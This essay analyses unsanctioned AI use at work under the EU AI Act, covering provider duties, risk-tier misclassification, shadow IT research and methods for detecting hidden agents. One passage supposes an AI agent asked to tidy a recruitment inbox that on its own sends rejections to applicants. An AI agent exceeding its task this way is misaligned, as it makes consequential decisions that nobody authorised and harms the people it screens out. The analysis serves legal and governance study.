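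Calling the employer a deployer does little by itself to protect the applicants. The heavier deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the chatbot is not one unless somebody has changed its purpose. If nobody has, nobody owes the high-risk duties. An employer that changes the purpose becomes a provider as well as a deployer, so it cannot owe only a deployer's high-risk duties for this one use.

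The recruiter could in theory take on the roles of provider and deployer herself, because the Act's definitions of both include natural persons. But Yusifli (2024), in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act on Employment Relations*, observes that the Act doesn't define employers or workers or link them to the roles in the AI supply chain. In her analysis, employers are mostly deployers and workers are people whom AI systems affect. A worker who uses AI on other people has no obvious place in this scheme. The duties also assume an organisation. The recruiter would need a quality management system for herself and would have to appoint a competent person, presumably herself, to oversee the chatbot.

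A single afternoon's ranking therefore most plausibly makes nobody a provider. If the method is shared and used repeatedly on the company's account, the employer is the natural candidate, but it could do very little until it found out about it. The table shows some of the duties that Freshfields and Yusifli list and the knowledge each one requires.

| Duty for a high-risk system | Who owes it | What they would need to know |
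|---|---|---|
| Assess conformity before use begins | Provider | That someone is about to use the chatbot for hiring |
| Prepare technical documentation | Provider | What the chatbot does with the applications |
| Register the system | Provider | That there is a high-risk system to register |
| Assign trained people to oversee it | Deployer | Which outputs need overseeing |
| Ensure that input data is relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it | Deployer | What the recruiter pastes in |
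| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Deployer | Which account holds the conversation |
| Suspend use if the system may endanger people's rights, and report serious incidents | Deployer | That the chatbot is influencing decisions |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives before use | Deployer | Which staff the chatbot will assess, for instance for promotion |
| Tell applicants about the system and explain its role if they ask | Deployer | Whom the chatbot ranked |

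The employer can't make up for much of this later. A conformity assessment must be done before the system goes into service, and the recruiter finished her ranking the same day. If the employer discovers the conversation in time, it could still keep it and explain to a rejected applicant what happened. Training is the main step it could take without knowing about any particular use. In February 2025, Freshfields described a duty on both providers and deployers to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy, with more thorough training in sensitive areas such as HR.

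The chatbot company is also unlikely to notice that an employee is using its product for a high-risk task. Schnurr finds no direct duty for third parties to tell the original provider when they change a system's purpose. He also thinks a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor every way they use its system.

An employer that becomes a provider will also need technical information about the chatbot. The chatbot's maker can escape the duty to help under Article 25(2) by ruling out high-risk uses. It might still owe some help under Article 25(4), which sets general duties for third parties that supply systems, tools, services or components for high-risk AI, because, as Schnurr notes in CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), that paragraph has no matching exception. However, the two sides would have to specify the help in a written agreement,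 and a recruiter with a private login has only the chatbot's standard terms.

### Off-label use in medicine

Medical-device law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. A device's legal status also depends on the use its manufacturer intends, and doctors sometimes use devices for other purposes, called off-label use.

In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi sold a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, and said it wasn't meant for medical use. Its competitor Brain Products asked a German court to stop the sales, arguing that the system was a medical device and lacked the required certification. The system plainly fit the relevant directive's wording, which covered equipment for investigating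 a physiological process. But the Court pointed out that many sports products also measure how organs work without any medical use.

The ruling supports a narrow view of a chatbot provider's responsibility. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's ability to rank CVs doesn't show that its provider intends that use. But the Court was deciding whether a manufacturer needed certification for its product, not who takes on the manufacturer's duties when a customer uses the product for something else, so the ruling can't settle the recruiter's case under Article 25. The Court was also interpreting a different law, since replaced by the Medical Device Regulation, which still defines devices by their intended purpose.

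In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether two popular models would give the kind of clinical advice that US regulators treat as the work of a medical device. Neither model was authorised as a device for this purpose, but both readily gave such advice across a range of scenarios. A hospital that bought software to do the same job might need an authorised product, while a doctor could get a similar answer by typing a question into a chatbot. The study tested what the models can be made to do and did not measure how often doctors rely on them.

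The Medical Device Regulation has a rule similar to Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act. Under Article 16, a person who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. It would be surprising if every doctor who used a device off-label for one patient became its manufacturer, which is some reason to doubt that a single chatbot conversation makes an employee a provider under the AI Act. But a recruiter's use of a chatbot has fewer safeguards than a doctor's off-label use of a device. A doctor has professional training and duties to the patient, who is usually in the room. Most recruiters have no comparable professional regulator, and the applicants don't know about the chatbot.

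Medical-device makers must also plan to look for systematic misuse or off-label use after a device's launch, so that they can check whether its stated purpose is still correct. If chatbot makers had such a duty, widespread use for ranking CVs would be evidence that a stated purpose excluding recruitment no longer described the product. The makers would face the monitoring problem that Schnurr describes, although a provider can learn that many people use its chatbot for CVs without identifying each employer.

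### When an AI agent reaches a high-risk purpose

So far somebody has always asked for the ranking, but an AI agent may rank people without an explicit request. Suppose the recruiter gives an agent access to her email and calendar and tells it to fill Thursday's interview slots. If there are eighty applicants and five slots, the agent has to choose whom to interview. She hasn't used the word "rank", but it is fair to say she delegated the choice. Suppose instead she tells it to clear the recruitment inbox, and it sends rejections to applicants whose CVs look weak. The agent has then made hiring decisions, although she only wanted a tidy inbox.

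Schnurr considers a case in which a provider adds planning and the use of external tools to a general-purpose system, and a company connects the resulting agent to systems across the organisation. The agent may then contribute on its own to high-risk purposes for which no operator has deployed it. He concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The rule requires somebody to have modified the purpose, and an agent can't take on a provider's duties because it isn't a person or an organisation.

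The agent's provider arguably bears some responsibility, because it designed the planning and tool use and knows most about what the system tends to do. The employer arguably does too, because it could have withheld access to the recruitment inbox or required a person to approve outgoing messages. Schnurr doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between them and asks for guidance. The Commission's draft doesn't settle it either, because its rule on agents still requires an intended high-risk purpose, and nobody intended one in the inbox example.

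The rules on misuse don't cover this case either. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, even the deployer of a high-risk system doesn't have to anticipate new malicious uses, such as an attacker hijacking an agent to act beyond its intended scope. The inbox agent can exceed its scope without an attacker, and nobody has classified it as high-risk. An investigator looking into the rejections might find that the employer had permitted access to the inbox and that the recruiter had asked the agent to clear it, but no evidence that anyone had decided to use AI for hiring.

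## Misclassified, unclassified or correctly rated low risk

The inbox agent's rejections are an *unclassified use* because they never entered the scheme and so have no tier. A *misclassified use* has a tier that doesn't match its actual risk. This can happen because somebody rated a tool for one task and an employee uses it for another, or because a use has changed since somebody rated it correctly. Many undeclared uses belong in the bottom tier, so an employer that treats them as low-risk happens to be right.

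An unsanctioned use of AI is evidence that tier schemes get such use wrong only if it belongs in a higher tier. In recruitment, a single column in a table can separate a high-risk use from a low-risk one.

### Reformatting applications and scoring applicants

The European Commission's draft guidelines explain why a tool that organises CVs is exempt while one that scores candidates is high-risk. Converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories may count as preparation because it gives the information no weight, whereas a suitability score may lead an employer to reject the applicant. The Commission treats analysis and filtering as a continuum, so analysis that influences who reaches the next stage counts as filtering.

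The legal basis for the harmless end is the exemption in Article 6(3). The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, lists four conditions, any of which is enough. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
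- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age isn't necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them from their age would be.

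The Commission reads the exemption more strictly than Gasiola and colleagues do. It treats the four conditions as exhaustive and wants them interpreted narrowly, so a provider can't claim the exemption just because it thinks its system is harmless. A system that scores or ranks its input, or labels documents "useful" and "less useful", generally doesn't perform a narrow procedural task. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) agrees with this reading of the draft and warns that the line "can be a fine one".

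An exempt system is still assessed under the scheme, and its provider must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept this duty but cut two items from the registration form. A recruiter who uses a chatbot to do the same job as an exempt CV organiser leaves no such record. She can't claim the exemption either, because it is only for providers. The chatbot itself doesn't need an exemption if its maker has properly ruled out its use in hiring. The Commission wrote its examples for systems, so they apply to her conversations only by analogy, but they are still the most detailed guide to which recruitment tasks worry lawmakers.

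### Four borderline cases

Suppose the recruiter pastes eighty CVs into her private chatbot and asks for a table of names, degrees and years of experience. This use is unclassified, but a low tier would have been right if the table is all she gets. Putting eighty people's personal data into a private account is a separate problem, which these tiers don't measure. If the chatbot adds a column headed "fit", it is also evaluating the candidates, and that can affect whom she invites to interview even if she didn't ask for the column.

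Now suppose she reads all the applications herself, picks five people and pastes her shortlist and notes into the company's approved assistant, which the register lists as low-risk for drafting. If she asks it to improve the document, it can correct her wording or point out that her notes contradict a CV, because the Commission accepts quality checks on finished human work. But if it proposes replacing her fifth candidate with her ninth, it has gone beyond improving her result. The Commission says lawmakers chose "improve" rather than "review" to exclude materially different results. The assistant is listed as low-risk in both cases, although that rating was correct only for drafting.

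A use can also change after somebody has rated it. Suppose the HR department declares that it uses the assistant to write job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter supplies. The Commission would exempt a system that did only this. Some months later, a recruiter types only the job title and a line about the role, and the assistant makes up the qualifications. In the draft, a system that does this is high-risk, because the qualifications in an advertisement strongly influence who gets the job. If the assistant adds an unnecessary degree requirement, some suitable people won't apply. The use became riskier because the recruiter typed less, but the register entry, "writing job descriptions", still looks accurate.

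The low rating can also be correct for a use that nobody declared. If a shop manager uses a private chatbot to spread lunch breaks across a shift, the Commission leaves that everyday decision outside the high-risk tier, provided that nobody's total break time changes. Assigning tasks by who is available or nearby is also outside the tier. But if the manager tells the chatbot to give the best shifts to whoever answers customers fastest, the chatbot is allocating work by individual behaviour, which is on the Annex III list.

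Much unsanctioned use is probably more like the lunch breaks than the ranking. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard about drafting and coding from their interviewees, and the studies they review also report data analysis, presentations and messages to customers. Those studies also report "operational decision support", which is harder to classify because it could mean anything from choosing a stationery supplier to deciding which pump to shut down.

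### When errors are systematic

Errors are *systematic* if they have a predictable direction. A missing entry causes this kind of error because the scheme treats the use as if it were in the bottom tier, which Gasiola and colleagues describe as a residual category for everything that fits nowhere else. If that rating is wrong, it is too low. A tired clerk who mistyped tiers at random would rate some uses too high and others too low.

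Minimal risk is the lowest tier, so if treating an undeclared use as minimal-risk is a mistake, the rating must be too low. This follows from the scheme's structure, even if nobody is trying to avoid duties. The incentive to choose a low tier, which Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking, is an additional problem for uses that somebody does classify.

We can't infer the number of errors from their direction, which also depends on the scheme's default. An employer that bans every tool it hasn't approved formally rates the lunch-break chatbot too high, and paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft can have a similar effect in law. But if nobody notices a banned use, it gets no more oversight in practice than a minimal-risk one.

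### A worked example with assumed numbers

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 staff, 400 use AI without declaring it. Of these 400, 20 (5%) use it for a high-risk task. The register lists another 10 people whose high-risk use the company knows about. Everyone else counts as low-risk by default.

The register captures only 10 of the 30 high-risk users. The company is wrong about the other 20 and right about the remaining 980 people, so a compliance officer could truthfully report that it treats 98% of staff correctly. An empty register would be right about 97%, because most people aren't doing anything high-risk. A scheme can therefore score well on overall accuracy without finding the few high-risk users.

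If only 0.5% of the undeclared users had a high-risk task, there would be 2 of them, and the register would capture 10 of 12. In general, if *r* is the high-risk share of undeclared users, the register captures

10 / (10 + 400*r*)

of all high-risk users. It captures exactly half when *r* is 2.5%.

| High-risk share of the 400 undeclared users | Undeclared high-risk users | Staff with the right rating | High-risk users on the register |
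|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 99.8% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 1% | 4 | 99.6% | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| 2.5% | 10 | 99.0% | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 5% | 20 | 98.0% | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| 10% | 40 | 96.0% | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The errors run in the same direction in every row, but the register has a minor gap in the top row and misses most of what it is meant to record in the bottom row. The strength of the claim about tier schemes therefore depends on *r*, which has to be measured because no legal text can supply it.

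### How concealment distorts the measurement

The obvious way to measure *r* is to ask people, but those with a high-risk task may be less willing to answer honestly. Suppose that they admit their AI use 30% of the time and that the other undeclared users do so 60% of the time. The company surveys all 400:

- of the 20 high-risk users, 6 admit it;
- of the other 380, 228 admit it;
- so 6 of the 234 people who admit using AI are high-risk users, or about 2.6%.

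The true share is 5%. If the company took the answers at face value, it would think there were 6 undeclared high-risk users and that its register captured 10 of 16, which looks tolerable. The true figure is 10 of 30, which would probably look too low.

Concealment distorts the high-risk percentage only if high-risk users and other AI users conceal their use at different rates. If 30% of each group admitted their use, the survey would count about 120 AI users instead of 400, but around 5% of them would still be high-risk. If 60% of high-risk users admitted their use and 30% of the others did, the survey would put the high-risk share at about 9.5%, nearly double the true figure.

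There is some evidence that people hide their more important uses of AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. This is fairly weak support for the assumed gap, because there is no matching figure for unimportant tasks and an employee's most important task may be a presentation to the board, which isn't high-risk in the legal sense. A recruiter who thinks of a chatbot as a smarter spreadsheet may also see nothing to hide.

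There is better evidence that people underreport AI use in general. Ling, Kale and Imas (*Underreporting of AI Use*, 2026) note that self-reported estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers, and found a significant gap between the answers. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, would explain the gap, although students may also overestimate how much their classmates use AI.

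*Hidden Topics* (2026) describes the list experiment, a method for asking sensitive questions. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. This works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the rest.

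In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a version with two lists to study AI use among paid survey participants. Of the 2,500 people they recruited, they asked 504 directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and gave the lists to the other 1,996. They point out that their wording also covers AI use that a study allowed. An employer that asked staff whether they had "used AI in hiring" would have the same problem, because a yes could refer to scheduling interviews. The employer would have to ask specifically about scoring or ranking.

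Even with a well-worded question, the imaginary company is too small for this method. If the 400 undeclared users are split into two equal groups, and their answers vary with a standard deviation of about one statement, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 5% from 0.5%. Reducing the error to one point would take about 40,000 people. A list experiment might work for a national survey, but a single employer would need another method, such as reading logs or interviewing the HR department.

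### Is missing data a failure of classification?

*Shadow AI in Organisations* (2026), a framework for finding and managing unsanctioned use, puts detection first because, it argues, organisations "cannot manage shadow AI they cannot see". This suggests an objection to the claim that risk-tier schemes misclassify such use. A scheme can only rate the uses that somebody enters into it, so a use that nobody entered is unclassified rather than misclassified. If the recruiter's ranking is missing from the register, the employer has a problem with visibility, and the tiers themselves may be fine.

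The objection is right that such a use is unclassified rather than misclassified, and that no redrafting of the tiers would reveal a conversation in a private account. But a risk-tier scheme in effect treats unrated uses as minimal-risk, since neither carries any duties. A rejected applicant couldn't tell which kind of use had affected them. Whoever designs a scheme also decides what happens to unrated uses, so it is fair to attribute the results of that decision to the scheme.

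Better visibility also wouldn't be enough, because a company can log every prompt and still have only "drafting" in its register. The framework's discovery stage produces an inventory of tools, users or departments, access patterns and early signs of data exposure. To rate an entry, the organisation also has to know how much the output influences decisions, on a scale from informational to advisory, determinative and automated. An entry such as "Chatbot, HR department, daily" could be any of the four. The recruiter's ranking would probably be determinative, in a function that the framework lists as high-stakes, but somebody would have to look at how she used it to know that.

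### Can a scheme tolerate rare errors?

A defender of tier schemes could accept all this and still question whether it matters, since every scheme makes mistakes and investigating 400 people to find 20 is expensive and intrusive. The AI Act itself leaves minimal-risk systems alone because, as Gasiola and colleagues explain, lawmakers judged that regulating them would cost more than it was worth. If the true share is 0.5%, an employer might sensibly accept two undeclared cases.

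The best reply is about how to combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A common method is *expected risk*, which multiplies the probability of each harm, *P*(*E*), by its severity, *s*(*E*), and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Gasiola and colleagues point out that this method can make a very severe harm look minor if it is unlikely enough. They argue that the Act instead puts severity before probability. Lawmakers chose the uses in Annex III because their effects can be serious. On this reading, the employer's 20 missed cases out of 30 is a more relevant figure than 20 out of 1,000 staff, most of whom do nothing that belongs on the list.

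Gasiola and colleagues think a listed system may lose its high-risk status under Article 6(3) if harm is improbable. The Commission's draft leaves less room for tolerance, because none of its four conditions is about rarity. Neither position requires an employer to find every conversation, and a company's own scheme can set whatever tolerance its managers are willing to defend.

They do need a number they can defend, though, and it should include the people affected by the decisions. If each of the 20 undeclared users ranked eighty applicants, as the recruiter did, the errors would affect 1,600 people. If an employer could tell that there were only two such users, it might reasonably accept errors affecting 160 people.

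## Why registers miss the tools and uses that employees adopt

An employer can seldom tell whether it has two undeclared high-risk users or twenty. Premise 2, that unsanctioned uses are missing from the record used for classification, would explain why. Research on shadow IT supports the premise quite well for tools, because companies have long been discovering software that nobody had listed. It supports the premise less well for uses. Most of that software did one job, so a company that found it usually learned what people were doing with it, whereas a company that finds a chatbot usually can't tell what people use it for.

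### Why employees go around the IT department

The software employees bring in is often mundane. In *Shadow IT*, Silic and Back (2014) analysed an organisational database of unapproved software and found that people mostly used utility tools, content applications and "greynet" programs, which are networked software, such as messengers, that users install themselves.

To find out why people do this, Györy, Cleven and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the Shadows*, interviewed managers at ten Swiss and German organisations, mostly chief information officers (CIOs), who head IT departments. Four shortcomings of IT departments stood out: they adapted systems poorly to the way people worked, took too long to deliver, couldn't offer a prototype to try first, and supplied systems that cost too much at the start. The researchers did part of this work in the interest of Salesforce, which sells web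 services and so benefits from an explanation that blames slow IT departments. Still, a chatbot does better than an IT department on all four counts, because it takes on any task that a recruiter can describe, answers at once, and is free to try.

Other researchers give similar reasons. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic publications from 2000 to 2018. Of these, 41% mention shortcomings in the official systems, and the same share mention poor alignment between the IT department and the rest of the business. Slow IT departments and easier access to technology each appear in 21%, and the hope of saving money in 19%. These are shares of publications, so they don't measure how common each cause is in companies.

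When a tool is easy to buy, employees don't have to ask anyone for it. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) describes employees who upload a file to Dropbox instead of applying for an official remote connection. Cloud services like this are free or charge by use, so no manager receives a large invoice.

But people don't always turn to shadow IT because something is in their way. In Haag and Eckhardt's example, a new team member starts using WhatsApp because the rest of the team does. Klotz and colleagues describe research in which users and non-users of shadow systems found the official system equally useful. If that holds for AI, some staff will still prefer another chatbot when their employer buys everyone a good one.

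Registers may be especially poor at recording one-off work. Raković, Sakal and colleagues, in *Shadow IT*, found that people mostly use unofficial systems for non-routine problems that the official system has no function for. A recruiter with one afternoon to go through eighty CVs, for example, has that kind of problem. People's motives for using these systems may be changing, though. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes a shift from convenience to keeping the business running during the pandemic, and then to improving how an organisation works.

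Many people also don't realise they have broken a rule. Klotz and colleagues cite research in which 80% of the employees who violated IT standards didn't know it. They also report that four of nine organisations in Silic and Back's research had no policy covering shadow IT. A recruiter at a company without a policy could answer every question honestly and still not declare her chatbot.

### Tools that everybody knows about

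Some shadow IT stays off the register even when managers know about it, partly because it brings benefits. A third of the publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed mention higher productivity, and a quarter mention innovation. In one case, employees built a web platform that helped sales staff and engineers produce construction drawings, schedule orders and make calculations. The head of IT in a university department told Györy and colleagues that shadow IT was "the main innovation driver within our organisation".

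Klotz and colleagues use the term *shadow IT* only for covert systems and call systems that a department runs openly *business-managed IT*. Haag and Eckhardt apply *shadow IT* to open use as well. They note that IT managers may ignore unapproved software because enforcing the official system wouldn't be worth it. In that case, many employees may know about a tool that isn't on the register, and someone could add it without using detection software.

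Stricter enforcement could make the register less complete. Haag and Eckhardt hypothesize that blocking a tool would lead some of its users to hide their use, because people who already saw the official system as an obstacle would face a bigger one. They ask other researchers to test this. If they are right, a company might see fewer unapproved tools after a ban without knowing whether employees had stopped using them.

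### The evidence that IT chiefs underestimate shadow IT

The popular claim that CIOs greatly underestimate shadow IT has thin support. Klotz and colleagues write that CIOs "vastly" underestimate it, and Haag and Eckhardt put its true extent at ten times what CIOs suspect, but both cite the same 2015 trade-press story. A 2015 TechCentral.ie article with the same title as that story, *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT*, reports on a study by Cisco, which makes network equipment.

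Canale and Soulis, in their study of AI agents, present the claim as the conclusion of a systematic review by Klotz and colleagues. But Klotz and colleagues state it in their introduction, before the review itself. A vendor's finding from 2015 is thus now cited as a general academic finding, without anyone having measured it again.

Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* reports that IT departments estimated their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while data from the companies' networks showed 730, about 14 times as many. The network data covered millions of users at large Cisco customers in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia between January 2013 and July 2015. Such data is a good way to count services, but Cisco's customers may not be typical, and the post ends by recommending Cisco's own service for finding unapproved software.

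In a further round of Cisco's research, CIOs estimated 91 services and the true average was about 1,120, according to CIO Dive. Andras Cser of the research firm Forrester was sceptical, and told CIO Dive that his own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30% to 40%. If that means 30% to 40% of the services in use, the true total would be at most about 1.7 times what the IT department knew about, compared with 12 times in Cisco's data. Györy and colleagues cite another vendor-sponsored survey, in which IT departments misjudged the number of employees using consumer devices for work by nearly 50%, also a much smaller error than the CIOs made in Cisco's research.

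It is therefore reasonable to believe that IT departments miss many services, but not to use 10 or 15 as a multiplier. A count of services is also a poor measure of risk. The 679 services that the average IT department missed could include a payroll system or hundreds of websites that convert images, and the one payroll system would matter more to a tier scheme.

### What happened to 27 shadow systems after their discovery

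Canale and Soulis cite a study of what organisations did with 27 shadow systems once they were identified. The researchers reconstructed the systems' histories from interviews with people who had built, used or managed such systems. Organisations replaced 11 of the systems and phased out 4 without a replacement. They kept the other 12, leaving 8 with the business units that had introduced them and moving 4 to the IT department.

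The systems that organisations dropped typically used technology that was outdated or hard to connect to anything else, and also depended on one employee or an outside consultant. Organisations tended to keep systems that worked. When one bank found that its marketing department had its own customer database, which worked as intended, it added the database to its official register of applications and left the department in control of it.

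*A Multiple Case Study on the Nature and Management of Shadow Information Technology* reports similar findings from three companies. In 62% of cases, the companies decided to re-engineer the system they had found or to move some of the work to the IT department. Companies evidently value much of what they find, so employees who know this have some reason to come forward.

These outcomes may not be typical of the systems that nobody found. The interviews could only cover systems that people were willing to talk about. Companies also often discover a shadow system during a reorganisation or a large IT project, or when it breaks down and its users need help. A system that runs for six years will probably go through one of these events, but the recruiter's ranking lasted an afternoon and is unlikely to break in a way that makes her call the help desk.

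### Spreadsheets and the approved tool with an unknown use

Some of the 27 systems were spreadsheets, which resemble chatbots more closely than Dropbox does. Sales staff at a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) relied on an unofficial Excel underwriting system to help them close contracts and calculate damage ratios, which compare claims with premiums. The system had performance problems, used home-made connections to the company's data warehouse and depended heavily on outside consultants. The company eventually replaced it while moving to another version of Excel.

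A register could have correctly listed Excel as an approved spreadsheet program without showing that sales staff were using it to work out the terms of reinsurance contracts. They were using an approved tool for an unapproved task, years before anyone had a chatbot at work.

IT departments seem to have accepted the gap. Nine of the ten organisations that Györy and colleagues studied left scripts and macros, small programs that automate work inside other software, at least partly to their users. Nine also kept software under the IT department's control, so the organisations generally controlled which programs people installed more tightly than what people built with them. At one bank, the CIO had a budget for taking over scripts that had become critical to the business.

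Errors in these home-made systems can be common. Györy and colleagues cite an error rate above 90% for decentralised spreadsheets, which presumably means that over 90% of spreadsheets contained at least one error, not that over 90% of cells were wrong. Klotz and colleagues also list errors and inconsistent data among the recognised risks of shadow IT.

### What changes with a chatbot

Unsanctioned AI use has much the same causes as other shadow IT, and a tool that nobody paid for is about as hard to find. But identifying an AI tool reveals less about what people use it for. If a company finds that its HR department uses an unapproved file-storage service, it knows that people are storing and sharing files. It still has to find out which files, and the answer may be alarming. If it finds a chatbot, the department may be using it to translate a letter, rewrite a policy or choose whom to interview.

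Excel can be used for many tasks, but somebody has to build each function, and the result is a file. An auditor can open the file, read the formulas and see that column F ranks job applicants. The formulas will also work the same way next month. When a recruiter ranks applicants with a chatbot, the function exists only in a prompt and its answer, perhaps in a private account, and the recruiter can replace it a minute later by asking for something else.

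Haag and Eckhardt distinguish between bringing in unapproved technology and repurposing approved technology, for example by using Microsoft Word to convert and edit a PDF. They treat repurposing as a workaround rather than shadow IT, but they count unapproved changes to an approved tool as shadow IT. This distinction works reasonably well for ordinary office software, because most repurposing is as harmless as converting a PDF. But almost every new prompt to a chatbot repurposes it a little, and some of those prompts belong in the high-risk tier.

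So premise 2 holds for chatbots in a slightly different form. A register may list every tool employees use and still omit most of what they do with those tools. Finding more tools would help with missing tools, but much less with missing uses.

### What each way of looking can reveal

Companies can fill the gaps in a register in several ways. Klotz and colleagues mention technical monitoring, scans of installed software, employee surveys, reviews of the company's IT architecture and requests to the help desk. Companies can also use purchase records. The table compares four common methods as applied to AI tools.

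| Method | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Paid subscriptions, who pays for them and when they renew | Free accounts, AI features in software the company already owns, and what people do with any of them |
| Network logs | Which AI services company devices contact, how often, and sometimes how much data they send | The task, and any use outside the company network |
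| Endpoint scans, which examine individual computers | Installed programs, their settings and AI software that is running at the time | The task, and any use on devices the company doesn't manage |
| Staff declarations | The task, the data and how far the output influences a decision | Uses that people forget, don't think of as AI or prefer not to mention |

Only the last method directly reveals purpose, which is what most tier schemes classify. It is also the only one that depends entirely on people being candid and recognising what they are doing. The three technical methods are more objective, but they directly identify only the tool.

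Reading the prompts would answer both questions, and a company that provides its own chatbot accounts may be able to do that. Whether it should depends on policy and privacy law. It would still learn nothing about private accounts.

The methods work better in combination. If network logs show that the HR department contacts a chatbot every Thursday, the employer can ask a recruiter there what they use it for on Thursdays. That is more likely to get a useful answer than asking everyone in a company of 1,000 whether they have "used AI", but the employer still has to rely on what the recruiter reports.

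### Finding unapproved agents

AI agents are harder to find than chatbots because they don't need a website or even a product name. Canale and Soulis developed Agent Detector, a program that looks for them on Windows computers. It runs once an hour, reads only information stored on the computer, and never blocks anything. If it finds an agent, it shows a notice that the user must acknowledge.

Canale and Soulis argue that an agent can't be detected by its behaviour alone. An agent exchanges messages with a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but for every agent one can imagine a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Because the two behave identically, a detector that looks only at behaviour must either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the twin. A developer's computer is full of programs that come close to being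 such twins, since ordinary tools for installing and testing software also download things and run commands.

Agent Detector therefore checks what a program is connected to as well as what it does. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for services that provide language models. It flags a program as a probable agent if the program both connects to one of these services and runs commands. It also uses evidence from settings, installed software and the computer's record of past programs.

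Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeating the test five times on a single workstation. For comparison, they tried two rules based on behaviour alone, and both raised a false alarm about every twin. Agent Detector raised no false alarms about the twins and found every agent in most runs. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, so scanning time is unlikely to stop a company from using it.

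This is good evidence that identity helps, because the twins differ only in that respect. It is much weaker evidence about how many agents a company would find, because Canale and Soulis built both the detector and the agents it was tested on, and they say the test bench is too small to rank detectors. Even if the 12 agents had been a random sample of all agents, finding all 12 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 78%.

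The detector can also miss agents that run briefly or intermittently. It could link some connections to an AI provider for only a few minutes, and it detected an intermittent agent in about one scan out of three. If scans were independent, the probability of detecting such an agent at least once would be 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%, with eight hourly scans, but 56% with two. An agent that somebody uses every day is therefore much easier to find than one that clears a recruitment inbox on a single afternoon.

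Canale and Soulis kept Agent Detector from reading content to protect employees' privacy. It can detect an agent on the recruiter's laptop, but not whether the agent sorts invoices or rejects applicants. Two equally long conversations with the same chatbot about the same eighty CVs can produce a table of degrees in one case and a ranking in the other. These tasks belong in different tiers, but a detector that records only the tool and the traffic can't distinguish them.

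### Agents that create more tools

A register of agents may also go out of date faster than a register of ordinary software. Agents can write scripts, install packages and schedule tasks, and some of what they leave behind may be agents too. Canale and Soulis describe this with a simple model. Each month, the company retires a share *d* of its unapproved tools, each existing tool leads to *a* new ones on average without human help, and employees with agents create *n* more:

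Tools next month = (1 − *d* + *a*) × tools this month + *n*

Suppose each employee creates *n* tools a month, existing tools add new ones at a monthly rate *a*, and the company retires tools at a monthly rate *d*. If *d* is larger than *a*, the number of tools per employee eventually settles at *n* / (*d* − *a*). If *a* is larger, the number grows exponentially. In one of the paper's scenarios, *n* is 0.5 and *a* is 10%. If the company retires 5% of its tools a month, the number grows without limit. If it retires 15%, the number levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee, which is ten times the level in the paper's scenario without agents.

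Canale and Soulis chose these numbers for illustration, and they know of no measurement of how quickly agents create further agents. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, so the model can't show that such growth happens anywhere. But it shows why a yearly inventory might work badly for agents, since an organization must find a tool before it can deliberately retire it. The total is a poor guide to risk, because one script that screens applicants would matter more to a tier scheme than ten per employee that rename files.

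### Estimating what nobody has found

A company can sometimes estimate how many AI uses it hasn't found by comparing what two search methods turn up. Ecologists use this technique, called *capture–recapture*, for animals they can't count directly. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

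Suppose a company's network logs, followed up with a few questions, reveal 30 undeclared uses of AI. An amnesty, in which staff can declare their uses without penalty, reveals 40. Twelve uses appear on both lists. The logs thus found 12 of the 40 declared uses, or 30%. If they found 30% of all uses as well, then the 30 uses in the logs are 30% of the total:

Total = (30 × 40) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different uses, so an estimated 42 are on neither list. Because only 12 uses appear on both lists, chance can change the estimate a lot. Even if all the assumptions hold, the 95% range for the total is roughly 65 to 130.

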